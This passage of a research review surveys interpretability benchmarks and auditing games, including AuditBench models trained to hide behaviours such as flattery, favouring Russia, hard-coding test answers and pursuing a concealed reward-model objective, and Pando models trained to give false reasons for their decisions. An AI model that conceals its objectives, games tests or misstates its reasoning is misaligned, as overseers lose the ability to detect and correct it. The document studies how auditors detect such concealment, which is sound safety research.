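| Explanation of the normal model on a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
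| Explanations of the two models on an untagged image, against each other | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

For dogs, the explanation matches the tag slightly better when the model doesn't use the tag than when it does. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. Bastings and colleagues' precision scores cannot measure how often a method highlights a tag the model doesn't use, because they cover only models that learned the shortcut.

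Adebayo and colleagues also concluded that explanations of untagged images would not alert the engineer. The last row only partly supports this. A similarity below 0.4 is weak on their scale, so the two models' explanations did differ. But an engineer usually has no normal model for comparison, and an explanation cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

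In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. Warning participants about possible shortcuts lowered the median to 2, but only for those using TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names. Someone looking for hidden behaviour in a language model often cannot name the concept in advance.

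### Compiled programs and trained circuits

Planting a shortcut determines which input matters, but not how the network processes it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) determine the processing too, with a compiler called Tracr that turns short programs into Transformers by writing the weights directly instead of training them.

One of these programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Given "xacx", it first marks each "x", producing 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, producing 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the marking step into a feed-forward layer that works as a lookup table, and the averaging step into an attention head that weights all positions so far equally. Each variable has its own dimension in the model's activations. Researchers can therefore check whether a method finds the right layer, head and variable.

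Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero. These networks also lack superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Lindner and colleagues created superposition by training a projection that compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, but components that were entirely zero stayed in the model.

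Gupta and colleagues instead train ordinary Transformers to compute in the same way as a Tracr program. Suppose a network reads "xacx" and the researchers replace the activation of one component with its value on "acac". If that component's assigned job is to mark each "x", the output should become 0 everywhere, because "acac" contains no "x". If the component has no assigned job, the output should not change. The training loss penalises departures from both requirements:

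$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\ N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big) + \lambda \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(y_b,\ N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} .$$

Here $H$ is the program, $N$ is the network, $b$ is the input, and $s$ is the other input, which supplies the replacement value. $V$ is a variable of the program, $\Pi(V)$ is the component assigned to it, $U$ is a component assigned no variable, and $y_b$ is the correct output. The last term is the ordinary task loss. Earlier work trained without the middle term, and Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the circuit then affected the output. With the middle term, their 16 main models met both requirements on every validation example. The full collection has 86 models.

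Even in a model with a planted circuit, the ground truth depends on how one intervenes. Gupta and colleagues found that only the planted circuit mattered when they replaced activations with their averages, but components outside it also mattered when they set activations to zero. The loss allows such a component to add a constant to the computation, and zeroing the component removes that constant. Researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable, but Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely true.

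They scored circuit-finding methods by AUROC, the probability that a connection in the circuit gets a higher score than one outside it. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network. An earlier comparison had found no clear difference between the two, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from a gradient, did poorly, but its variant with Integrated Gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The trained models had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they made no errors, and Integrated Gradients works better under those conditions.

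A full explanation requires finding a circuit and then working out what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests the second step with 84 semi-synthetic circuits and 163 descriptions of components. The paper's agent observes a component, proposes what it does and tests the proposal by intervention. It produced useful explanations with each of four language models, but no model was best throughout.

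### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

InterpBench's models have too few features for a meaningful test of sparse autoencoders, so researchers build artificial activations from known features instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. Three common types of autoencoder explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance in these activations but recovered almost none of the directions. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data.

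*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses larger and more realistic data, in which features are correlated and some are special cases of others. One type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. Real activations have no planted features to compare with, so a researcher could easily mistake good reconstruction for success. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore uses the same kind of synthetic data to test whether autoencoders that score higher on benchmarks also recover the planted features better.

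### MIB and interventions as a stand-in for truth

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Nobody planted a circuit in these models, so the effects of interventions have to serve as ground truth.

One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. To test a proposed circuit, the researchers leave its activations alone and replace everything else with values from an altered sentence that has a different answer. Faithfulness is

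$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is how far the model favours the original answer over the altered one, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit left alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. A large circuit can easily reach 1, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network to all of it. Their circuit-model distance is the average gap between $f$ and 1 across sizes, and 0 is perfect.

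A good score therefore means that a small part of the network is enough to preserve the behaviour under this kind of replacement, though other circuits might preserve it too. The altered input also partly defines the task. If it replaces "Mary" with a random new name, the circuit only has to distinguish "Mary" from that name.

MIB includes one InterpBench-style model with a planted circuit for the same sentences, which allows a comparison between the two kinds of ground truth.

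| Method | Planted circuit: AUROC (1 is best) | GPT-2 Small: distance (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: distance (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same with Integrated Gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

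Exact patching measures the effects that Barez and colleagues treat as the ground truth for attribution. It is the best method on GPT-2 but does worse than random scores on the planted circuit, with an AUROC of 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow. It also measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change at once. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.72, so the scores do seem to contain information about the circuit.

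By contrast, information flow routes, which rely on similarity between vectors instead of interventions, find the planted circuit about as well as edge attribution patching but do far worse on the real models. With only one small planted model, it is hard to know which result to trust.

MIB's other track tests whether a method can locate a variable that the model supposedly computes. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, while 30 + 47 doesn't. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, replacing that part of the activation with its value from 30 + 47 should change the model's answer to 17 + 25 from 42 to 32.

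The ground truth here is a hypothesis about the model's algorithm, which can be wrong. Every method performed at chance on the carry variable in Gemma-2 2B, and the best result in Llama-3.1 8B was 65 percent. Mueller and colleagues note that these models may not compute a carry at all, or may store it in a form the methods cannot detect. Ding and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with word alignment. MIB also leaves out examples the model gets wrong, so it does not test explanations of mistakes.

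Results were much better on multiple-choice questions, where several methods could locate the position of the right answer. Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the activations by maximising the benchmark's own score on training examples, did best overall. Features from sparse autoencoders were generally no better than the raw dimensions of the activations. In tests of how Gemma-2 represents a city's country, the learned direction scored an average of 57 percent across layers, compared with 53 percent for raw dimensions and 49 percent for autoencoder features.

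*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that competitors improved on these results by combining several methods to find circuits and by using non-linear transformations of the activations to find variables. The non-linear transformations need a control, because a sufficiently flexible one might construct the variable from other information instead of finding it.

### Pando and models that misdescribe their own rule

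*Pando* tests whether looking inside a model reveals more than talking to it, which MIB does not test. It uses 720 copies of the small language model Gemma-2-2B, each trained to follow a different decision tree. Each input describes a car, a film or a request to an AI system, using ten fields such as price or colour. Half the fields are numbers and half have two possible values. Each tree uses one to four fields. For example, a model might answer "yes" only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples. If it did not follow its rule on more than 95 percent of held-out inputs, they replaced it with a new one trained from a different random seed.

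A third of the models learned to give their real rule as the reason for an answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, based on fields the rule doesn't use, and the rest weren't trained to give reasons. The models that give false reasons are a simpler version of models researchers train to conceal a behaviour.

An investigating agent sees ten inputs with the model's answers, along with the output of one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 uses this to write down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new inputs. Only the tool differs between agents. The researchers also prove a limit on how much a tool can help even an ideal investigator:

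$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)} .$$

Here $Y$ is the model's answer to a new input $X$, $W$ is the tool's output, $D$ is the ten examples and $V$ is the model's stated reason. $I$ measures how much information $W$ adds about $Y$ beyond what $X$, $D$ and $V$ already provide. If $W$ adds nothing, there can be no gain. If it adds 0.02 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), the gain is at most 10 percentage points. A faithful stated reason therefore leaves little for an interpretability tool to add.

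The table gives the share of new answers that each agent predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten examples | No training in reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP (gradients with a modified backward pass) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
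| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens (word predictions from intermediate layers) | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, but with a search over possible decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the model for its reasons works best when the reasons it gives are true. Otherwise, gradient methods improve an agent's predictions by about 3 to 5 points over the examples alone, and the other tools add almost nothing. The difference is larger for naming the right fields. On models that weren't trained to give reasons, RelP had an F1 of 78.4 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for the examples alone. An agent can correctly identify price as a relevant field and still predict badly because it has the wrong cutoff. When the rule had four fields, every agent using GPT-5.1 predicted correctly only 57 to 61 percent of the time.

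The last row makes the gradient result less impressive. A simple program generated many decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples, and took a vote among them. Without using the model's internals, it was about as accurate as plain gradients, and with false reasons it nearly matched RelP. The program did have an advantage, because it was built for rules that are trees and GPT-5.1 was not told that the rule was one. Still, an investigator could evidently have got some of what gradients added by making better use of the ten examples.

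The agents also could not choose their examples. An investigator who could change one field at a time would probably find many of the deciding fields without any tool. The researchers suggest letting agents choose their queries as a next step. With only three random examples, RelP's advantage was about 10 points, so interpretability tools seem most useful when few queries are available.

### Which field is present and which field decides

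To find out why most tools did not help, the researchers used each tool's output to score each field. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores came from which field was scored, its value, and whether the rule used it. The table covers the five two-valued fields in the car models.

| Tool | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
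| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features, favouring rare ones | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, most active | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The autoencoder method that favours rare features scores a field by the number of feature descriptions that mention it. A car's condition averages 123 mentions when the rule uses it and 110 when it does not, while its colour averages 0 either way. An investigator who relied on these counts would always rank condition above colour. RelP's average score rises when the rule uses the field, from 2.5 to 9.0 for condition and from 1.8 to 10.0 for colour.

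This is probably because the model has to represent the whole car before it can apply its rule. Features for brands, prices and conditions are active because those words are in the text, whether or not the rule uses them. A gradient, by contrast, should be small for a field that the rule ignores.

Gradients also suit this test particularly well because they score every word, and each rule depends on fields that appear as separate words in the input. If a model's decision depended on something the text only implied, such as whether a user seemed nervous, these scores might be much harder to interpret.

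The researchers gave the coding agent Claude Code about 25 hours to build a better investigator. It tried 78 versions, including some with autoencoder features and attention weights, but found no new source of information as useful as gradients. Its final version reached 82.7 percent accuracy on the car models, compared with 80.7 percent for RelP, mainly because it checked candidate rules more carefully.

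### Whether planted mechanisms are too simple

The usual objection to all these tests is that planted mechanisms are simpler and cleaner than learned ones. Each InterpBench model runs one small program, whereas a language model learns thousands of overlapping tasks. Gupta and colleagues accept that results on these models may not carry over to larger ones. *Pando* uses a real language model, but its rules involve at most four clearly labelled fields.

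They reply that a method that cannot find a circuit in such small models will not give faithful results on the largest ones. *Pando* makes a similar argument about auditing. In general this is fair, and failure on an easy case should count against a method unless there is a specific reason for it. But a model with a planted rule or circuit can be easy for a person to understand and still be unusually hard for a particular method. For example, the very small gradients in InterpBench's models plausibly explain why plain edge attribution patching does poorly on them, especially as the version with Integrated Gradients does well on the same models.

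Sparse autoencoders may have done poorly in *Pando* because they were trained on the original Gemma, before it learned any of the planted rules, and so may lack a feature for a rule the model acquired later. *Pando* mixed general text into the training data to keep the model closer to the original. Autoencoder features still gave little or no advantage over the examples alone, scoring 80.1 percent against 78.4 with web text and 82.5 percent against 83.0 with instruction data. This makes the mismatch a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Training new autoencoders on the altered models would test it more directly.

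Success on a planted model is weaker evidence than failure. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding found every planted token in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the label also depended on a second token. That drop would have been hard to predict from the first result, and real models almost certainly use more complicated cues than two tokens. A method should therefore pass tests on several kinds of planted mechanism before anyone relies on it for a model whose mechanism is unknown.

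MIB ranks the same methods on a planted circuit and on ordinary models, which suggests a way to measure how far such results carry over. The two rankings place exact patching and information flow routes differently. Repeating the comparison with the rest of InterpBench's models would show whether these differences are specific to one network or whether planted circuits favor methods that work less well on ordinary models.

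## Language models trained to hide a known behaviour

The models in *Pando* answer yes or no based on a few labelled fields, but safety researchers want to find behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An auditing game tests whether they can find such behaviours. One team trains a language model to behave in a concerning way and to hide it. A second team, which doesn't know the behaviour, tries to identify it, and the first team can then check the answer. Researchers call the trained model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments.

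The ground truth in this auditing game covers only what the model does, whereas InterpBench's planted circuits provide ground truth for how the network does it. An auditor can therefore win using a tool that is partly wrong about how the network works, as long as it points to the right behaviour.

### A game with four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues played this game in 2025 with a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes what the model was trained to hide. Its hidden aim was to please its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. The model's training text included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such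 as liking recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 and hide that it was doing so.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The methods in the game included sparse autoencoders and prompting the model outside its usual role, either to write the user's side of a conversation or to continue plain text. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, before their own work, success at this task depended crucially on access to the model's training data.

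One model and four teams are too few to rank the methods. The same people also cannot repeat the game with different tools, because they now know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in a different game, about models that deliberately do badly on tests, prompting alone was not enough to identify those models.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and trained 56 models for it to investigate. The models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third hard-codes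 the answers to the tests when a programming problem is impossible.

The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways. In transcript training, the model learned from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In document training, it learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models readily described their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained the models further not to disclose it, in a weaker and a stronger version. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two strengths of concealment. All of them still showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did.

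The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It can always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of target and configuration 16 times, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

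With ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones, an agent could identify some models' hidden behaviours just by listing common faults such as flattery and excessive agreement. The differences between tools are therefore more informative than the success rates.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, having it write the user's turn, or having it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
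| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that tries many scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Choosing the first words, with many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with many prompts at once | 58.0% |

For the tools in the last three rows, an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the target and returns the results. Sheshadri and colleagues call these tools scaffolded. They need no access to the target's internals, and they were the three best tools overall.

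Five tools used the model's internals. Two steered the model by adding a fixed direction to its activations while it wrote. One steered it towards honesty and the other towards the kind of reply in which models had admitted their behaviour. The other three tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (word predictions from an intermediate layer) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how much these five tools changed the success rate on average, compared with chat alone.

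| How the target learned the behaviour | Weaker concealment | Stronger concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | less than 1 point | −3.8 points |

The tools helped only on the easiest targets. This is disappointing for interpretability, because the concealment training targeted prompts that extract admissions and had no term that would hide anything in the activations. However, the comparison is limited because the autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools always returned results for the same 50 generic prompts, so an agent that suspected something could not run them on a more revealing conversation. It could give the scaffolded tools a hint about what to look for.

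Training method mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits of document-trained models with weaker concealment, but in only 22.2 percent of those of transcript-trained models with stronger concealment. On the latter group, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Continuing plain text worked best on document-trained models, succeeding 86.6 percent of the time with weaker concealment and 82.6 percent with stronger. These models had learned about their behaviour from text without chat formatting, so a prompt without it probably leads them to reproduce something like their training documents. If a behaviour developed from rewards, with no documents describing it, there might be no such text to recover.

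### Why useful evidence often goes unused

Running the agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with cheaper tests. In one, a language model that has been told the planted behaviour judges whether a tool's output would lead an auditor towards that behaviour. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

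Part of the gap arises because the agent seldom uses the tools it has. It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The agent with the ordinary version succeeded only about 15 percent of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. When the agent could choose the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would have written anyway.

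Tools can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its effort on these. Petri's summaries helped the agent find one model's tendency to defer to users even when they are wrong, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But the agent explored less by itself when it had the summaries, and its successes on a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37. In about half the runs where it read the summaries, the agent tested ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that it almost never considered otherwise.

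Relevant evidence helps only if it leads the agent to the right hypothesis. For the model that hard-codes test answers, the autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The connection is obvious to someone who already knows about the hard-coding, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was writing its solutions to fit the tests.

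The autoencoder did better on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained version with weaker concealment. With the autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the scaffolded prompting tools, so the behaviour could be found without access to the model's internals.

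The gap affects how other tests in this field should be read. A judge who knows the answer measures whether the evidence is present, while an auditor has to find it in a long output without knowing what to look for. An informed judge's score is therefore an upper limit on how much the tool can help an auditor of the same ability. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might come closer to that limit.

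### Natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method makes the output easier to read. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the error

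$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The researchers report the share of variance explained, $1 - \mathcal{L}/\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2$, where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always answering with the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the text accounts for 70 percent. Their autoencoders reach 60 to 80 percent.

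This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep the explanations in ordinary English, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text that produced each activation. They found little sign of a private code, since paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French hardly affected the reconstruction. But the explanations contain many false statements about the input, and the rate stays roughly constant through training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included the name of a specific chronicle that doesn't appear in the passage. The explanations are more reliable about general themes than about details, and statements are more reliable when they recur over several neighbouring tokens.

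The researchers used the model from the game by Marks and colleagues for their auditing test. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the published game. An audit succeeded if the report established that the model knew of its reward model's biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it puts chocolate in recipes.

Agents with the natural-language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data. Typically the agent got the model to show one of its odd preferences, applied the autoencoder across the reply, and found explanations that mentioned known reward model biases. The autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case. They had features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

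When agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented Oxford documents, search alone did very well and the natural-language autoencoder added nothing. These agents even beat those with access to all the data, which mostly searched the later training stages, where they expected the fault to be. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd preferences that agents found, but it did link those preferences to a common cause.

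The test probably favoured the new tool in three ways. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward model bias in the same model. A version trained at a later layer often mentioned individual preferences but never reward models, so an auditor without that earlier work could easily have chosen the wrong layer. Researchers who used gold links to choose an attention layer had a similar advantage. The team also extended an earlier study's marking rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, and tuned the rules on 22 reports until the automated grader agreed with two of the researchers.

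The remaining advantage is that the verbaliser starts as a copy of the audited model, so it has also learned about the Oxford paper. When it receives an activation about chocolate in a recipe, it might add the link to reward models from its own training, even if the activation contained no such link. That would still help an auditor, but the explanation would be wrong about what the audited model represented at that moment. One could test this by giving the same verbaliser activations from the original Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the documents, and counting how often its explanations still mention reward models.

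### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, questioned whether model organisms are realistic enough for such tests. They suspected that narrow fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples about a single topic, changes the model's activations everywhere, even on text unrelated to that topic.

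To find out, they ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{n,j}\right).$$

Here $j$ is the token's position, $n$ is the sample, and $h$ is the activation in the middle layer. When the researchers converted these averages into words, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. The averages would have contained little about the fine-tuning topic if fine-tuning had affected only that topic. Adding the differences back to the model's activations had a similar effect. When the researchers asked one model, trained to express a love of cats, for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its steered reply began with a "cozy cat coffee".

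They then gave this information to an agent based on GPT-5 and had it investigate 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some had learned to give bad advice, some played a game with a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats.

| Agent | Found the broad objective | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
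| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The traces look like overfitting. When every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its error by always representing cake. Minder and colleagues removed the difference direction from three fine-tuned models, and all three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning text. Two got better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests the permanent bias had made those predictions worse.

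Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant left few or no traces. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow data weakened the traces left by narrow fine-tuning. One part ordinary text to ten parts narrow data made a clear difference, and with equal parts, no agent's average grade was above the level for naming the broad topic. One of the three models in this experiment also learned the false facts less well as the share of ordinary text grew.

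A tool that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore have detected only the topic of the training data. "Something to do with cakes" is a real finding, but it is much easier to reach than an account of what the model does and when. AuditBench's document-trained models are narrow in this sense, but its internal tools did not compare the target models with the original Llama, so their modest results do not show how well such a comparison would have worked.

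### The Model Organism Lottery

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same behaviour into models in different ways and measured how easily interpretability tools found it. They used two models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and three harmless behaviours. One was a set of eight false facts about baking, such as adding a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Another was a preference for Italian food, and the third was a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

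Six of the seven training methods fine-tuned a finished model. They used transcripts, documents, or pairs of responses in which the preferred one shows the behaviour, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, called integrated, added the pairs to the model's original preference training, where they made up less than 2.5 percent of the data. This comes closer to how a behaviour might arise by accident. Repetitions with other data brought the total to 61 models.

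A behaviour that appears more often should be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions showed it about equally often. The table gives the results for submarines in OLMo. The scores come from applying the logit lens to the difference between the trained model and its predecessor. At each position in the text, a judge who knows the behaviour marks which of the 100 most likely tokens are relevant to it. The score is the total probability of the marked tokens, averaged over all positions.

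| Training method | Military responses that mention submarines | Score in the second-to-last layer | Score in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, integrated | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Pairs, afterwards, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Pairs, afterwards, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

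In the last layer, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, although the model with the lowest score mentions submarines slightly more often than the model with the highest. The layer matters just as much, since unmixed transcript training gives the best of the five scores in the last layer and the worst in the layer before it. Testing the logit lens on only one of these models, in one layer, could therefore have led to very different conclusions about it, depending on which model and layer were chosen.

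Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest results for activation oracles and steering in every case, but the order of the other training methods changed with the behaviour and the base model. In eight comparisons on OLMo with activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' finding, perhaps because Szablewski and colleagues trained the mixed versions until they showed the behaviour as often as the unmixed ones.

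The spread is probably not due to chance in training. The researchers retrained the baking models with the training data in two other orders, and the results barely changed. They also applied each judge to models with a different behaviour, to measure how high a score could get by chance. On prompts unrelated to the behaviour, sparse autoencoders scored above that level for only one of twelve models, and only slightly.

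Distillation made the behaviours even harder to find. The researchers trained 96 clean models, the students, on the responses of the trained models, with Gemma learning from OLMo and OLMo from Gemma. They again matched how often the behaviour appeared. An investigator who read the activation oracle's descriptions identified the behaviour 41.1 percent of the time for the trained models and 16.3 percent for their students. The figure was 5.6 percent for students whose teacher had learned from pairs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student learns the behaviour from its teacher's ordinary writing and so does not pick up the unnatural style of the original training data.

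Two models that show a behaviour equally often can still differ in other ways. One might mention submarines in passing while another devotes a paragraph to them, and the measure would count each as one mention. The models are also small and their behaviours trivial. Even so, the results show that a single model organism can't support general conclusions, and most of the early demonstrations of these tools used only a few model organisms, made in one or two ways.

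### What prompting alone can find

If an auditor can find a behaviour by talking to the model, success with an interpretability tool is weak evidence that the tool helped, because the auditor may have learned the answer from the conversation. The relevant measure is the improvement over a black-box baseline, which in *Pando* was only a few points for the best tools.

Szablewski and colleagues checked this by giving an investigator samples of each model's writing on unrelated subjects. The samples revealed the behaviour of two OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents, so the researchers left both out of the main results. For the other models, the investigator found almost nothing. This shows that the behaviour does not spill over into other subjects, but samples on unrelated subjects are an easy baseline to beat. Someone who thought to ask about war would see submarines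 mentioned in three out of four replies, but might not notice anything odd, because the untrained OLMo mentions them in 21 percent of such replies.

A weak baseline makes interpretability look better than it is. In AuditBench, having the model continue plain text did not help when the agent wrote its own prompts, but it was the most effective tool when an auxiliary model wrote them. Success rose from about 35 to 58 percent with the same model and the same kind of access. Minder and colleagues' black-box agents could ask 50 questions but had no such help. The interpretability agents' advantage in that study, 91 percent to 39, would probably shrink against black-box agents with better prompts. It is unlikely to disappear, since activation differences alone were enough for 82 percent.

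Averaging results over many behaviours can overstate how much a tool helps. Almost any tool can appear to succeed on a model that flatters every user, because the agent sees the flattery in its first few conversations. Tests should therefore report results separately for the behaviours that a strong black-box agent misses. In AuditBench, the closest match to these cases is the group of transcript-trained models with stronger concealment, where neither using model internals nor better prompting helped much.

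### Behaviours that nobody planted

These testbeds closely resemble one realistic situation, in which someone fine-tunes an openly available model on a narrow set of data for a hidden purpose and passes it on. An auditor who has the original model can compare the two, and Minder and colleagues' results are good evidence that this would often reveal the topic of the fine-tuning data.

Models trained to hide a known behaviour provide much weaker evidence about a behaviour that emerged during a developer's ordinary training, from varied data and rewards over many stages. Such a behaviour may leave only faint traces, and there may be no earlier version of the model without it to use for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues found that most of their tools' best results depended on that comparison. When they applied the logit lens to the submarine models alone, no score in the last layer exceeded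 about 0.00001, even for the model that had scored 0.687 with the comparison.

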